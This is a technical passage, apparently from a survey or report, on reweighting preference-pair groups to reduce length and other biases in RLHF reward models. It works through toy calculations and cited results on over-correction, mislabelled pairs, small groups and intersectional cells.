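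The improvement also disappears if the model can measure length. A reward of 0.01 per word produces the best lead in every bin, so minimax training learns the same reward as average-loss training. Grouping by sign avoids this problem. Any positive reward per word raises the loss above 0.693 on the bias-conflicting pairs, and any negative reward does the same on the bias-aligned pairs, so minimax training learns a reward of zero per word.

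### Where to put the cut points

The essential split is between pairs where the chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one and pairs where it is longer. This split is the same whether the lengths are compared by difference or by ratio. When two answers are close in length, however, counting words, tokens or characters can change which one is longer, especially in code, so the developer should choose a unit before looking at the results.

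Pairs with nearly equal lengths provide little information about length bias. If a model's reward is 0.01 per word, its loss on a pair where the shorter response is preferred is 2.13 when the gap is 200 words and 0.72 when it is 5. A group made up half of each would have an average loss of 1.42, which understates how badly the model does when the lengths differ substantially. Putting near-ties in a separate group solves this, but training could give that group more weight just because its pairs are hard to judge. Fixing the group's weight would prevent this.

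More length groups are useful if the strength of the bias changes with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

Suppose the data has 1,000 pairs of short answers, in which the longer answer wins 90% of the time, and 1,000 pairs of long answers, in which it wins 60% of the time. Grouping the pairs only by whether the longer answer wins gives 1,500 bias-aligned and 500 bias-conflicting pairs, and minimax training weights the two groups almost equally.

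| Groups | Longer answer wins, short pairs | Longer answer wins, long pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 90% | 60% |
| Two groups, by sign | 75% | 33% |
| Four groups, by sign and by short or long | 50% | 50% |

With two groups, the longer answer wins in half of the reweighted data overall, but a model can still lower its loss by rewarding length in short answers and penalising it in long ones. Splitting each of these groups into short and long pairs removes both patterns. A plot of how often the longer answer wins at each length shows where to split. Each split makes the groups smaller, and only 100 of the bias-conflicting pairs in this example are short.

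### Sampling and testing by sign

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use the two groups to balance training data. They train small reward models on separate aspects of quality and use them to choose which pairs an assistant should learn from. Before training each reward model, they split its pairs by sign, counting equal lengths as bias-aligned. If the groups make up shares $f_+$ and $f_-$ of the data, the share of bias-aligned pairs in the new sample is

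$$\hat f_+ = \frac{e^{f_+/\tau}}{e^{f_+/\tau} + e^{f_-/\tau}}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how far the sample moves towards balance. For an 80/20 split, the bias-aligned share falls to 65% with $\tau = 1$ and 57% with $\tau = 2$. The toy model's lead becomes $(f_+ - f_-)/\tau$, which is 0.6 when $\tau = 1$. Below about 0.43, the formula increases the imbalance, and $\tau = 0.3$ raises the bias-aligned share to 88%.

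Zhang and colleagues also subtract a penalty proportional to the length gap from the score difference. They do this both in the training loss and when they use the finished model, so the subtraction may do little by itself, because a model can cancel it by adding the same amount per word to its raw scores. Their main result is that training an assistant on a selected 30% of the pairs can beat training on all of them, but this tests the whole selection method and does not isolate the effect of balancing lengths.

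Zhao and colleagues use the groups only for testing. To reduce the bias, they alternate between updating the small length network and the reward model. They train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. For two starting models, the table compares the method's accuracy on held-out preference pairs with that of ordinary training and two earlier methods. One earlier method subtracts a fixed amount per token, and the other, ODIN, has separate outputs for length and quality.

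| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, chosen longer | Qwen2.5-7B, chosen shorter | Gemma2-9B, chosen longer | Gemma2-9B, chosen shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The ordinary Gemma model does worse than chance when the chosen answer is shorter. This is hard to see from its overall accuracy of 66.4%, partly because the chosen answer is longer in 58% of the test pairs. Bias fitting changes overall accuracy by less than one percentage point for both models. If the two groups count equally, accuracy rises from 68.8% to 69.7% for Qwen and from 64.2% to 67.7% for Gemma. So bias fitting mostly moves Qwen's errors from one group to the other, but it clearly reduces Gemma's errors on balanced data.

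The reward models also chose better answers when picking the best of eight. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma.

Neither method is minimax, because Zhang and colleagues fix their sampling shares in advance and Zhao and colleagues never weight the groups. The two reward-model studies therefore support the choice of groups more than they support adversarial weights. The clearest minimax results for groups that combine a bias with the label still come from work on image and text classifiers, such as that of Sagawa and colleagues.

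### When the longer answer is better

Length is sometimes a valid signal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and that some users ask for them. Equalising the groups could therefore remove a correct preference.

A short calculation shows how much it removes. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer with probability $p$ on some kind of prompt. If training multiplies the weight of each bias-aligned pair by $u_+$ and each bias-conflicting pair by $u_-$, the best lead for the longer answer is

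$$m = \ln\frac{u_+\,p}{u_-\,(1-p)} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u_+}{u_-}.$$

The last term is the same for every prompt. Giving equal weight to groups of 800 and 200 sets $u_+/u_-$ to 1/4, which lowers the longer answer's lead by 1.39. Equal group weights therefore act as a fixed penalty on the longer answer if the model is flexible enough to fit each kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Longer answer wins in the labels | Lead before | Lead after | Predicted probability after |
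|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a detailed explanation | 95% | 2.94 | 1.56 | 83% |
| Typical | 80% | 1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| Length makes no difference | 50% | 0 | −1.39 | 20% |

The model still prefers long answers where annotators overwhelmingly do, but it now strongly favours the shorter answer where annotators are indifferent. Weighting the groups equally is right only if the whole imbalance between them is due to bias.

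If careful reviewers would choose the longer answer 65% of the time and the original annotators chose it 80% of the time, the lead should fall from 1.39 to 0.62. In the toy model, fixed group weights of 0.65 and 0.35 produce this drop. The developer can estimate the 65% by having reviewers judge a random sample of pairs again. The danger is also smaller when the imbalance is smaller. In the training data of Liu and colleagues, the longer answer wins about 60% of the time, so equal weights would lower the lead by 0.41.

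Over-correction already occurs in widely used reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer, and then with a padded version of that correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise ones and 184 for the incorrect ones. A model without a length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both pairings.

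An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Curation differs from group weighting, but these results show that attempts to remove a length bias can overcorrect.

The over-correction would not have shown up in a simple correlation between reward and length. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the over-corrected models, still had a positive correlation of 0.27 on a general benchmark, where the longer answers may have been better.

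### Mislabelled pairs

Labelling mistakes are concentrated in the bias-conflicting group, the pairs where the shorter answer is labelled better. If the longer answer really is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators choose the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of length, this group will contain 180 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, an error rate of about 31%. In the other group, 20 of 740 labels will be wrong, or about 3%.

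| Group | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Bias-conflicting | 180 | 80 | 30.8% |

On this data, average-loss training can produce a model that recognises the better answer and gives it a 90% chance of winning, whether that answer is longer or shorter. This model has no length bias, but its loss is much higher on the bias-conflicting group (0.781) than on the bias-aligned group (0.165).

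Minimax training raises the weight of the bias-conflicting group from 26% to 55%. The model then gives the better answer a 72% chance of being preferred when it is longer and 97% when it is shorter. It still ranks both kinds of pair correctly, but the training has created a preference for short answers that the original model did not have.

Subtracting a baseline from each group's loss, as with prompt domains, needs more care here. A reference model trained only on bias-conflicting pairs could reach a loss near zero by always choosing the shorter answer. The baseline should come from a model trained on both groups, or from pairs with several labels each. Relabelling also takes relatively little work, because most of the wrong labels are in the smaller group. In the example, checking 260 pairs would find 80 of the 100 wrong labels.

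### Biases that the groups do not name

Correcting for length can strengthen another bias. Suppose the more confident answer wins 65% of the bias-aligned pairs and 85% of the bias-conflicting pairs. If 80% of the original pairs are bias-aligned and 20% are bias-conflicting, the more confident answer wins 69% overall. Giving the two groups equal weight raises this to 75%, which makes confidence a better predictor of the label.

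*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of trade in a small assistant, Llama-3.2-3B, trained with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The experiment did not use group weights, but equal weights on the sign groups also act as a length penalty, so they could have the same side effect.

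Ordinary reward-model tests may not reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere. The assistant's answers change during training, and the new bias may appear only in those changed answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell these cases apart. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train an assistant or select its best answers, then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

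Fein and colleagues found several such biases in the same five reward models they tested for length:

- **Agreement with the user:** On questions a model could otherwise answer, it preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Confidence:** Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by expressing uncertainty.
- **Position:** Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% with the correct answer's place in a list of options.
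- **Writing style:** Rewards were weakly correlated with how much an answer resembled the output of particular language models.

Removing a matching direction from the models' internal representations reduced the effects of length, uncertainty and position. This did not work well for agreement with the user, because the direction for agreement also carried useful information. A sign group for agreement would face a similar difficulty, since users are often right.

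### Methods that need no groups

Group weights can only change how much existing pairs count. Another approach is to add pairs in which the bias does not predict the winner, which Liu and colleagues do by reusing answers from other prompts. They label an answer written for the prompt as the winner over one taken from elsewhere, and they label two answers from elsewhere as a tie. A long answer that won on its own prompt therefore loses when paired with an answer written for a different prompt, which weakens the link between length and winning. The same step weakens the link for bullets, bold text and stock phrases, without anyone having to identify those features first.

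The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million by adding new pairs that the original model predicted badly. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| With added pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

Assistants trained with the new reward model also wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. The drop in reasoning shows that the method has drawbacks too. The method targets properties that an answer has regardless of the prompt. Agreement with the user depends on what the user said, so moving the answer to another prompt may remove the bias the developer wants to correct.

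Tie training creates pairs of equally good answers that differ in the bias attribute, and labels each answer the winner half the time. If $m$ is the score difference within a tie, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+e^{-m}) + \ln(1+e^{m})\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines this loss with extra pairs that differ in real quality.

In the toy model, ties are less efficient than group weights. Adding 1,000 ties to the original 1,000 pairs lowers the lead from 1.39 to 0.62, and lowering it to 0.10 takes about 11,000 ties. Ties do have an advantage in a real model, though. The two answers in a tie are equally good, so the extra training acts mainly on the bias and does not give more weight to mislabelled pairs.

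In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues reduce the number of ties needed. They first train a model without ties, then choose the ties to which it gives the largest score differences, since a tie the model already scores equally needs no correction. They tested this on two artificial tasks with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using test data in which the misleading correlation was reversed. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on hotel recommendations and 68.4% on a task with misleading emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties.

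A third option is to hide the bias from the reward model. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, train a network to separate the information in an answer into a part that depends on the bias attribute and a part that does not. The reward model receives only the second part. In one test, each prompt included the user's guess. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened 80% of the preferred answers when the guess was correct, and 20% of the rejected answers when it was wrong. When the share of preferred answers with this opening varied from 10% to 80% in the test data, the method's lowest accuracy was 63%, and an ordinary reward model's lowest was 47%.

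This method requires only the attribute, not a record of whether the attribute agrees with the label, because it changes the information available to the reward model. It can also over-correct, since removing everything related to length may remove useful detail.

Good ties are hard to make for length because shortening an explanation usually changes what it explains, whereas deleting emojis leaves the rest of an answer intact. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties for natural preference data. Grouping by sign requires only the lengths and labels already in the dataset.

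## How fine should groups be, and what happens when some are very small?

In the length example, dividing the sign groups into short and long answers removed a pattern that remained with only two groups, but it left one group with only 100 pairs. Finer groups let training correct more failures, but they leave fewer pairs to learn from in each group and make each group's loss less reliable.

### Splitting cannot lower the worst-group loss

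Suppose a developer splits group $g$ in two, with a share $p$ of its pairs in part 1 and the rest in part 2. The group's loss and distribution are averages over the parts:

$$L_g(\theta) = p\,L_1(\theta) + (1-p)\,L_2(\theta) \le \max\{L_1(\theta), L_2(\theta)\},$$

$$P_g = p\,P_1 + (1-p)\,P_2.$$

The first line holds for every model, so the split cannot lower the worst-group loss. The second line implies that every mixture of the old groups is also a mixture of the new ones, so the set of mixtures cannot shrink. If the worst-group loss rises after the split, the test has become stricter and the model is no worse.

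If the developer keeps splitting groups, every pair ends up in its own group. The worst-group loss is then the highest loss on any single pair, and the mixture set contains every reweighting of the dataset. This objective is too strict to be useful. If two annotators disagreed about the same two answers, no model can get below the tie loss of 0.693 on both of their pairs. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so a single disagreement makes that useless model optimal.

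A developer can stop earlier by setting a minimum group size. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, study classifiers that must protect every group with at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, even when nobody has recorded the groups. If $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest loss among $N$ examples, then

$$\max_g L_g \le \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} \ell_{(i)},$$

because no group of that size or larger can have a higher mean loss than the $\alpha N$ worst examples. With 100,000 preference pairs and $\alpha$ at 1%, training would lower the mean of the 1,000 highest losses.

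When $\alpha$ is small, few examples influence each step, and Li, Yao and colleagues report lower accuracy. Labelling errors are another risk. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and a good reward model gives the better answer a 90% chance in every pair. Its loss is 0.105 on correctly labelled pairs and 2.303 on mislabelled ones. For any $\alpha$ up to 10%, training would use only mislabelled pairs and teach the model to prefer the worse answer. Their method therefore uses gradients as well as loss. It gives an example more weight when its gradient points the same way as the average gradient of the high-loss examples, and a variant uses the gradients to find and remove outliers.

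They also suggest a way to estimate a group's share without asking anyone to reveal their membership. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second flip decides the answer. If a share $b$ of people answer "yes", the group's estimated share is $2b - \tfrac12$. This estimate is too noisy for very small groups. With 1,000 annotators and a true share of 2%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points.

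### A split must separate pairs the model treats differently

Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.60 on code and 0.50 on chat, so code gets the extra weight. Two thirds of the chat pairs are casual conversation, with a loss of 0.30, and the rest are medical questions, with a loss of 0.90. Splitting chat by subject moves the extra weight to the medical questions. Splitting chat at random into two large halves gives each half a loss of about 0.50, so code remains the worst group. The random halves also have the same distribution, so the mixture set does not grow.

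A difference in loss can also come from unequal loss floors, as with code and chat. No floor is higher than 0.693, so a better model could reduce a loss of 0.90 on medical questions by at least 0.2. If the two parts had losses of 0.40 and 0.65 instead, annotator disagreement could explain the whole difference.

Alloula and colleagues tested two of their partitions with each group randomly split in half. In the table, $A$ is the misleading attribute, $Y$ the label and $S$ the bystander attribute. The results are averages over four datasets and two reweighting methods.

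| Partition | Number of groups | Worst $S$-group accuracy | Gap between $S$ groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(A,Y)$ | 4 | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| $(A,Y)$, halved at random | 8 | 0.778 | 0.041 |
| $(S,Y)$ | 4 | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| $(S,Y)$, halved at random | 8 | 0.700 | 0.072 |

The differences are well within the standard deviations, which are about 0.02 for accuracy and 0.03 for the gap. Splitting each $(A,Y)$ group in half also leaves the best achievable divergence from the unbiased data at 0.113, as expected from the refinement argument.

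They also tried finer groups with real meanings in the Civil Comments dataset. They split comments that mention gender into those that mention men and those that mention another gender, and separated mentions of Christianity from mentions of other religions. Neither change made a significant difference with group DRO or resampling. This is limited evidence about finer groups, because grouping by $A$ or $S$ without the label had not helped in the first place.

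Alloula and colleagues conclude that finer groups are unlikely to do harm and may help a developer who does not know which attribute matters. But their groups were fairly large. The smallest random halves held about 3% of the data (roughly 100 X-rays or 1,900 digits), and the gender groups came from about 4,450 comments. The results are weak evidence about a group with 0.05% of the data.

### Fifty pairs with half the weight

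If one group in a dataset of 100,000 pairs has only 50 pairs, and group DRO gives that group a weight of 0.5, each of its pairs carries $0.5/50 = 1\%$ of the training signal, compared with 0.001% under average-loss training. A mislabelled pair in that group therefore counts 1,000 times as much as it would under average-loss training, and five of them make up 5% of the signal.

The weighting also makes the whole dataset behave like a much smaller one. If losses vary by the same amount in every group, a weighted average over the data is as noisy as a plain average over

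$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_g \alpha_g^2 / N_g}$$

pairs. Here that is about 200. The other 99,950 pairs share half the weight, but the noise comes almost entirely from the 50.

The algorithm itself can become unstable. The updates of Ramesh and colleagues include the factor $N/N_g$, so a single draw from this group with a loss of 1.31 and a step size of 0.1 multiplies the group's weight by $e^{262}$. The group then has nearly all the weight until the other groups accumulate similarly large losses. A step size of 0.0001 reduces the multiplier to 1.3, but the weights of the large groups then change very slowly.

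A model can also easily memorise 50 pairs. In the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Even with a strong penalty on the parameters, accuracy in this smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group.

### Small groups with high losses by chance

A group with few pairs can look badly served by chance. If single-pair losses have a standard deviation of $s$, the mean loss of a group of $N_g$ pairs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{N_g}$. For example, if a reward model assigns a 75% probability to the answer it scores higher in every pair, and is right 75% of the time, its loss is 0.288 when it is right and 1.386 when it is wrong. The mean loss is then 0.562 and $s$ is 0.476.

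If we divide 100,000 such pairs at random into groups of equal size, every group has the same true loss, but the highest measured loss rises with the number of groups. The table uses a normal approximation.

| Number of groups | Pairs in each | Expected highest measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.72 |

With 1,000 groups, the model appears to do worse than a coin flip on the worst group, even though it is equally good on all of them. For $K$ groups of equal size, the expected excess is at most $s\sqrt{2\ln K / N_g}$.

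When group sizes differ, the smallest groups are the most likely to have the highest measured loss. Suppose the same data contains 20 groups of 4,975 pairs and 10 groups of 50. The standard error of the measured loss is 0.007 for the large groups and 0.067 for the small ones. One of the ten small groups has the highest measured loss about 99% of the time, though they hold only 0.5% of the pairs.

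Later in training, memorisation causes the opposite error. As the model memorises individual labels in a small group, the group's training loss falls and so does its share of the new weight, but its loss on new pairs may still be high. A small group's training loss can therefore be misleadingly high or low, so a developer needs held-out pairs to know how the model is doing.

### The size and number of groups in theory

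The bound in *TPO* shows how the smallest group can limit what training learns. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters fitted to the available pairs and $\theta^*$ those that unlimited data would give. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\kappa\lambda}\max_g\left[2A_g\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_g}} + B_g\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N_g}}\,\right]}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $B_g$ is the highest loss a pair in group $g$ can have, and $A_g$ increases with $B_g$. The product $\kappa\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. If the groups are otherwise alike, the smallest one determines the maximum, and adding data to the others does not lower it.

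$N_g$ appears under two square roots, so the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs in that group, and going from 5,000 pairs to 50 makes the bound about 3.2 times larger. The number of groups, $K$, has a much smaller direct effect because it appears only in a logarithm. But in a dataset of fixed size, more groups mean smaller groups.

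This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller. The proof covers policies whose only trained part is a linear layer on fixed features, and it assumes that every allowed mixture of groups contains enough variety to determine all the parameters. The bound is also unlikely to be informative when the model has more parameters than the smallest group has pairs, which is nearly always the case for reward models.

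Other theoretical work asks how many pairs training needs in total. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, summarise the established answer. For a convex loss between 0 and 1, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best possible worst-group loss takes a number of samples that grows as

$$\frac{G^2D^2 + K}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $D$ the size of the parameter space. Each extra group therefore adds about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. If constants and logarithms are ignored, that is 100 samples per group for an error of 0.1 and 10,000 for an error of 0.01.

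Training can take fewer samples if only a few groups do badly. Nguyen and colleagues assume that for every model, at most $\beta$ groups have losses at least $\lambda$ above all the others. Then $\beta$ replaces $K$ in the formula. With 100 groups, 5 of them hard, and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the part that depends on the groups falls from 1,000,000 samples to 50,000. The basic version of their method first has to find the hard groups. This takes about $Kd/\lambda^2$ samples, which is practical for a model with few parameters but not for a large network. In their experiments on real data, the condition held around the best model, but the theory requires it for every model.

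Under this theory, useless splits increase the number of samples the guarantee requires. If a developer divides each of the five hard groups into ten random parts, all 50 parts have the same high loss, so $\beta$ rises from 5 to 50. The guarantee then requires ten times as many samples for the groups, even though the training problem has not changed.

These results also assume that the algorithm can draw a fresh example from any group whenever it needs one. A group with 50 labelled pairs runs out after 50 draws, and reusing those pairs does not satisfy the assumption.

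### Remedies for small groups

The table compares the remedies for the 50-pair group in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. Each row gives the largest share of the training signal that one of the group's pairs can carry. The group, or its replacement, is assumed to have a weight of 0.5 unless the remedy imposes a limit.

| Remedy | Formula | Signal per pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\max_g L_g$ | 1% |
| Size adjustment | $\max_g \big(L_g + C/\sqrt{N_g}\big)$ | 1% |
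| Stronger regularisation | $\max_g L_g + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | 1% |
| Limit on total change in weights, $\rho = 0.1$ | $\tfrac12\sum_g \lvert\alpha_g - N_g/N\rvert \le \rho$ | 0.2% |
| Limit on each group's growth, $c = 10$ | $\alpha_g \le c\,N_g/N$ | 0.01% |
| Partial pooling with a parent of 5,000 | $w_g L_g + (1-w_g)L_{\text{parent}}$ | 0.36% |
| More labels, up to 566 pairs | $N_g \ge (s/e)^2$ | 0.09% |
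| Merging into a parent of 5,000 | $L_{\text{parent}}$ | 0.01% |

Sagawa and colleagues adjust for group size by adding $C/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. The term estimates the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the group's test loss and its training loss. With $C = 1$, a group of 50 gets 0.14 added to its loss and a group of 10,000 gets 0.01. This helps when memorisation has made a small group's training loss misleadingly low. But it also makes small groups more likely to be upweighted by chance, because they need even less bad luck to become the worst group. A developer worried about chance would subtract a similar term instead. Alloula and colleagues used $C = 1$ in their group DRO experiments, so their results on finer groups already include this adjustment.

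**Stronger regularisation** makes memorising harder for the whole model. On the bird photographs, Sagawa and colleagues raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% with a strong penalty on the parameters, and to 86.0% by stopping training early. The penalty did not help their language model on sentence pairs, but early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. Early stopping therefore looks more promising for reward models, which are usually language models too, though it lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points compared with average-loss training. As in the hair-colour task, the penalty is no substitute for group weights. With average-loss training, it cut worst-group accuracy on the birds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

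*TPO* limits how far the group weights can move, in total, from the groups' shares of the data. This protects the average better than it protects against noise in a tiny group. With $\rho = 0.1$, the weight of the 50-pair group can still rise from 0.05% to 10.05%, about 200 times its share. Capping each group's weight at $c$ times its share, as Oren and colleagues did for topics, is stricter and guarantees that $N_{\text{eff}}$ is at least $N/c$. With $c = 10$, that is 10,000 pairs, but the small group never has more than 0.5% of the weight, so training may do little to improve the model on that group, even if it performs badly there.

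**Partial pooling.** This is a standard statistical compromise between trusting a small group's own loss and using its parent's. The parent is a broader category, such as medicine for questions about rare diseases. A common choice of weight is

$$w_g = \frac{N_g}{N_g + s^2/v^2},$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the true losses among the parent's subgroups. With $s = 0.476$ and $v = 0.05$, a group of 50 has $w_g = 0.36$ and a group of 4,975 has $w_g = 0.98$. If the small group's measured loss is 0.70 and the parent's is 0.56, the pooled loss is 0.61. Chance matters less as a result, but so does a real problem. A small group that really is unlike its siblings gets pulled towards them just as strongly as one that was merely unlucky. The developer also has to estimate $v$, which is difficult when most of the subgroups are small.

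**More labels.** Only new data addresses the shortage itself. In the toy model, a group needs 566 pairs for a standard error of $e = 0.02$, so the developer has to collect 516 more. At a share of 0.05%, finding them by random sampling would take about a million new pairs, so the developer would have to recruit annotators or write prompts that target the group. Asking more people to label the same 50 pairs would reduce labelling errors but would not add new prompts or answers.

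Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, consider how to spread new labels over the groups when the number available varies from round to round. In each round, their algorithm picks one group according to the current weights and spends the remaining labels on other groups chosen at random. With $r$ labels per round and $t$ rounds, the error is at most proportional to

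$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{r\,t}}.$$

Only the total $rt$ matters, so many small batches are as good as a few large ones. Halving the error bound takes four times as many labels. The guarantee requires a convex loss, but directing labels to the groups with the most weight could also guide data collection for a reward model. However, a group with a high loss floor could keep receiving labels that cannot improve the model.

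### Who loses protection when groups merge

Merging a small group into a larger one is an easy way to get a stable loss, but the small group then has little effect on that loss. Suppose 50 pairs about veterinary medicine have a loss of 1.20, and the developer merges them with 4,950 pairs about human medicine that have a loss of 0.40. The merged loss is 0.408. If the veterinary loss rose to 2.00, the merged loss would only rise to 0.416. An improvement of 0.01 on human medicine lowers the merged loss as much as an improvement of 0.99 on veterinary medicine, so training will mostly improve the model on human medicine.

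The more a small group differs from its parent group, the more it loses by being merged. If veterinary and human medicine questions need the same skills, extra weight on human medicine helps the veterinary questions too. But if a small group of annotators wants the opposite of what its parent group wants, extra weight on the parent makes the model worse for them.

Broad demographic categories can hide large differences among their members. Alloula and colleagues cite research finding that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. A group called "other" is even harder to interpret, because its members may have nothing in common except that each belongs to a small population. The group may have enough pairs for a stable loss, but training can lower that loss by fitting the largest subgroup within it.

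The choice of parent matters especially when the groups exist to correct a bias. In the length example, the smallest group holds the 100 pairs of short answers in which the shorter one won. Merging it with the other 900 pairs of short answers would create a group in which the longer answer wins 90% of the time, and no weight on that group could counter the bias among short answers. If the developer instead merges it with the 400 pairs of long answers in which the shorter one won, they can still raise the weight of all the bias-conflicting pairs, but can no longer adjust the correction separately for short and long answers.

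## Do intersections of attributes need groups of their own?

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of preference pairs from younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and a reward model has these losses:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Men | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both genders | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Grouping by gender gives two groups, each with a loss of 0.6, and so does grouping by age. A developer who checked both groupings would find no gap, even though the model's loss on half the pairs is well above 0.693, the loss of a coin flip.

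Reweighting cannot help either. Each one-attribute group has half its pairs in a cell with a loss of 0.3 and half in a cell with a loss of 0.9, so every mixture of these groups gives the two high-loss cells half the total weight, which they already have. A second model might have a loss of 0.65 in all four cells. Minimax training over gender or age groups would select the first model, because its worst group loss is 0.6 rather than 0.65. With the four cells as groups, it would select the second, because the first model's worst group loss would be 0.9.

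Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe the general problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, but no black women or white men. They found similar failures when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

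In preference data, annotators who disagree could produce such a pattern. Suppose younger women and older men prefer answer 1 with probability 0.9, while older women and younger men prefer it with probability 0.1. Women then split evenly, and so do men, younger annotators and older annotators. A reward model that receives only the annotator's gender can do no better than predict a tie, with a loss of 0.693. A model that receives both gender and age could reach 0.325, but only if it can learn the effects of combinations. If it adds one adjustment for gender and another for age, it still predicts a tie, because the adjustments to answer 1's lead have the same total for younger women and older men as for the other two groups.

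### Counting the cells

Crossing all the attributes would expose any such cell. Two genders, five age bands, six regions, four prompt domains and two length signs make $2 \times 5 \times 6 \times 4 \times 2 = 480$ cells. If 50,000 pairs were spread evenly, each cell would have about 104, but real data is uneven. The table works through an example of a common combination and a rare one, using invented shares and assuming the attributes are independent.

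| Attribute | Common combination | Rare combination |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 50% |
| Age band | 30% | 10% |
| Region | 40% | 5% |
| Prompt domain | 40% | 10% |
| Length sign | 80% | 20% |
| Expected pairs out of 50,000 | 960 | 2.5 |

Two or three pairs give almost no information about a cell's loss. Even with 104 pairs in each cell, the worst of 480 cells that the model serves equally well could look worse than a coin flip by chance, as in the earlier toy example.

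The number of annotators is a tighter limit. The demographic attributes alone make 60 cells, so 300 annotators would average five per cell, and a cell's loss would largely reflect those five people's tastes. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected safety ratings of AI-generated images from people in 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each combination and paid each person $22.50 to rate about 50 images. With about 24 people per cell and the same pay, 60 balanced cells would take about 1,440 people and $32,000.

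Crossing several biases creates the same problem. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that group reweighting scales badly beyond one misleading attribute, because each further attribute makes the rare groups smaller. They instead generate new images for those groups. With preference data, that would mean writing new answers and having people compare them.

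Computing time is not a problem with 480 cells, but it can be with many more attributes, since $d$ two-valued attributes make $2^d$ cells. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem that is unlikely to have a fast general algorithm. In practice, searching with simple regression worked well enough for them to train classifiers with roughly equal false-positive rates across all the groups that a weighted sum of 18 attributes can define.

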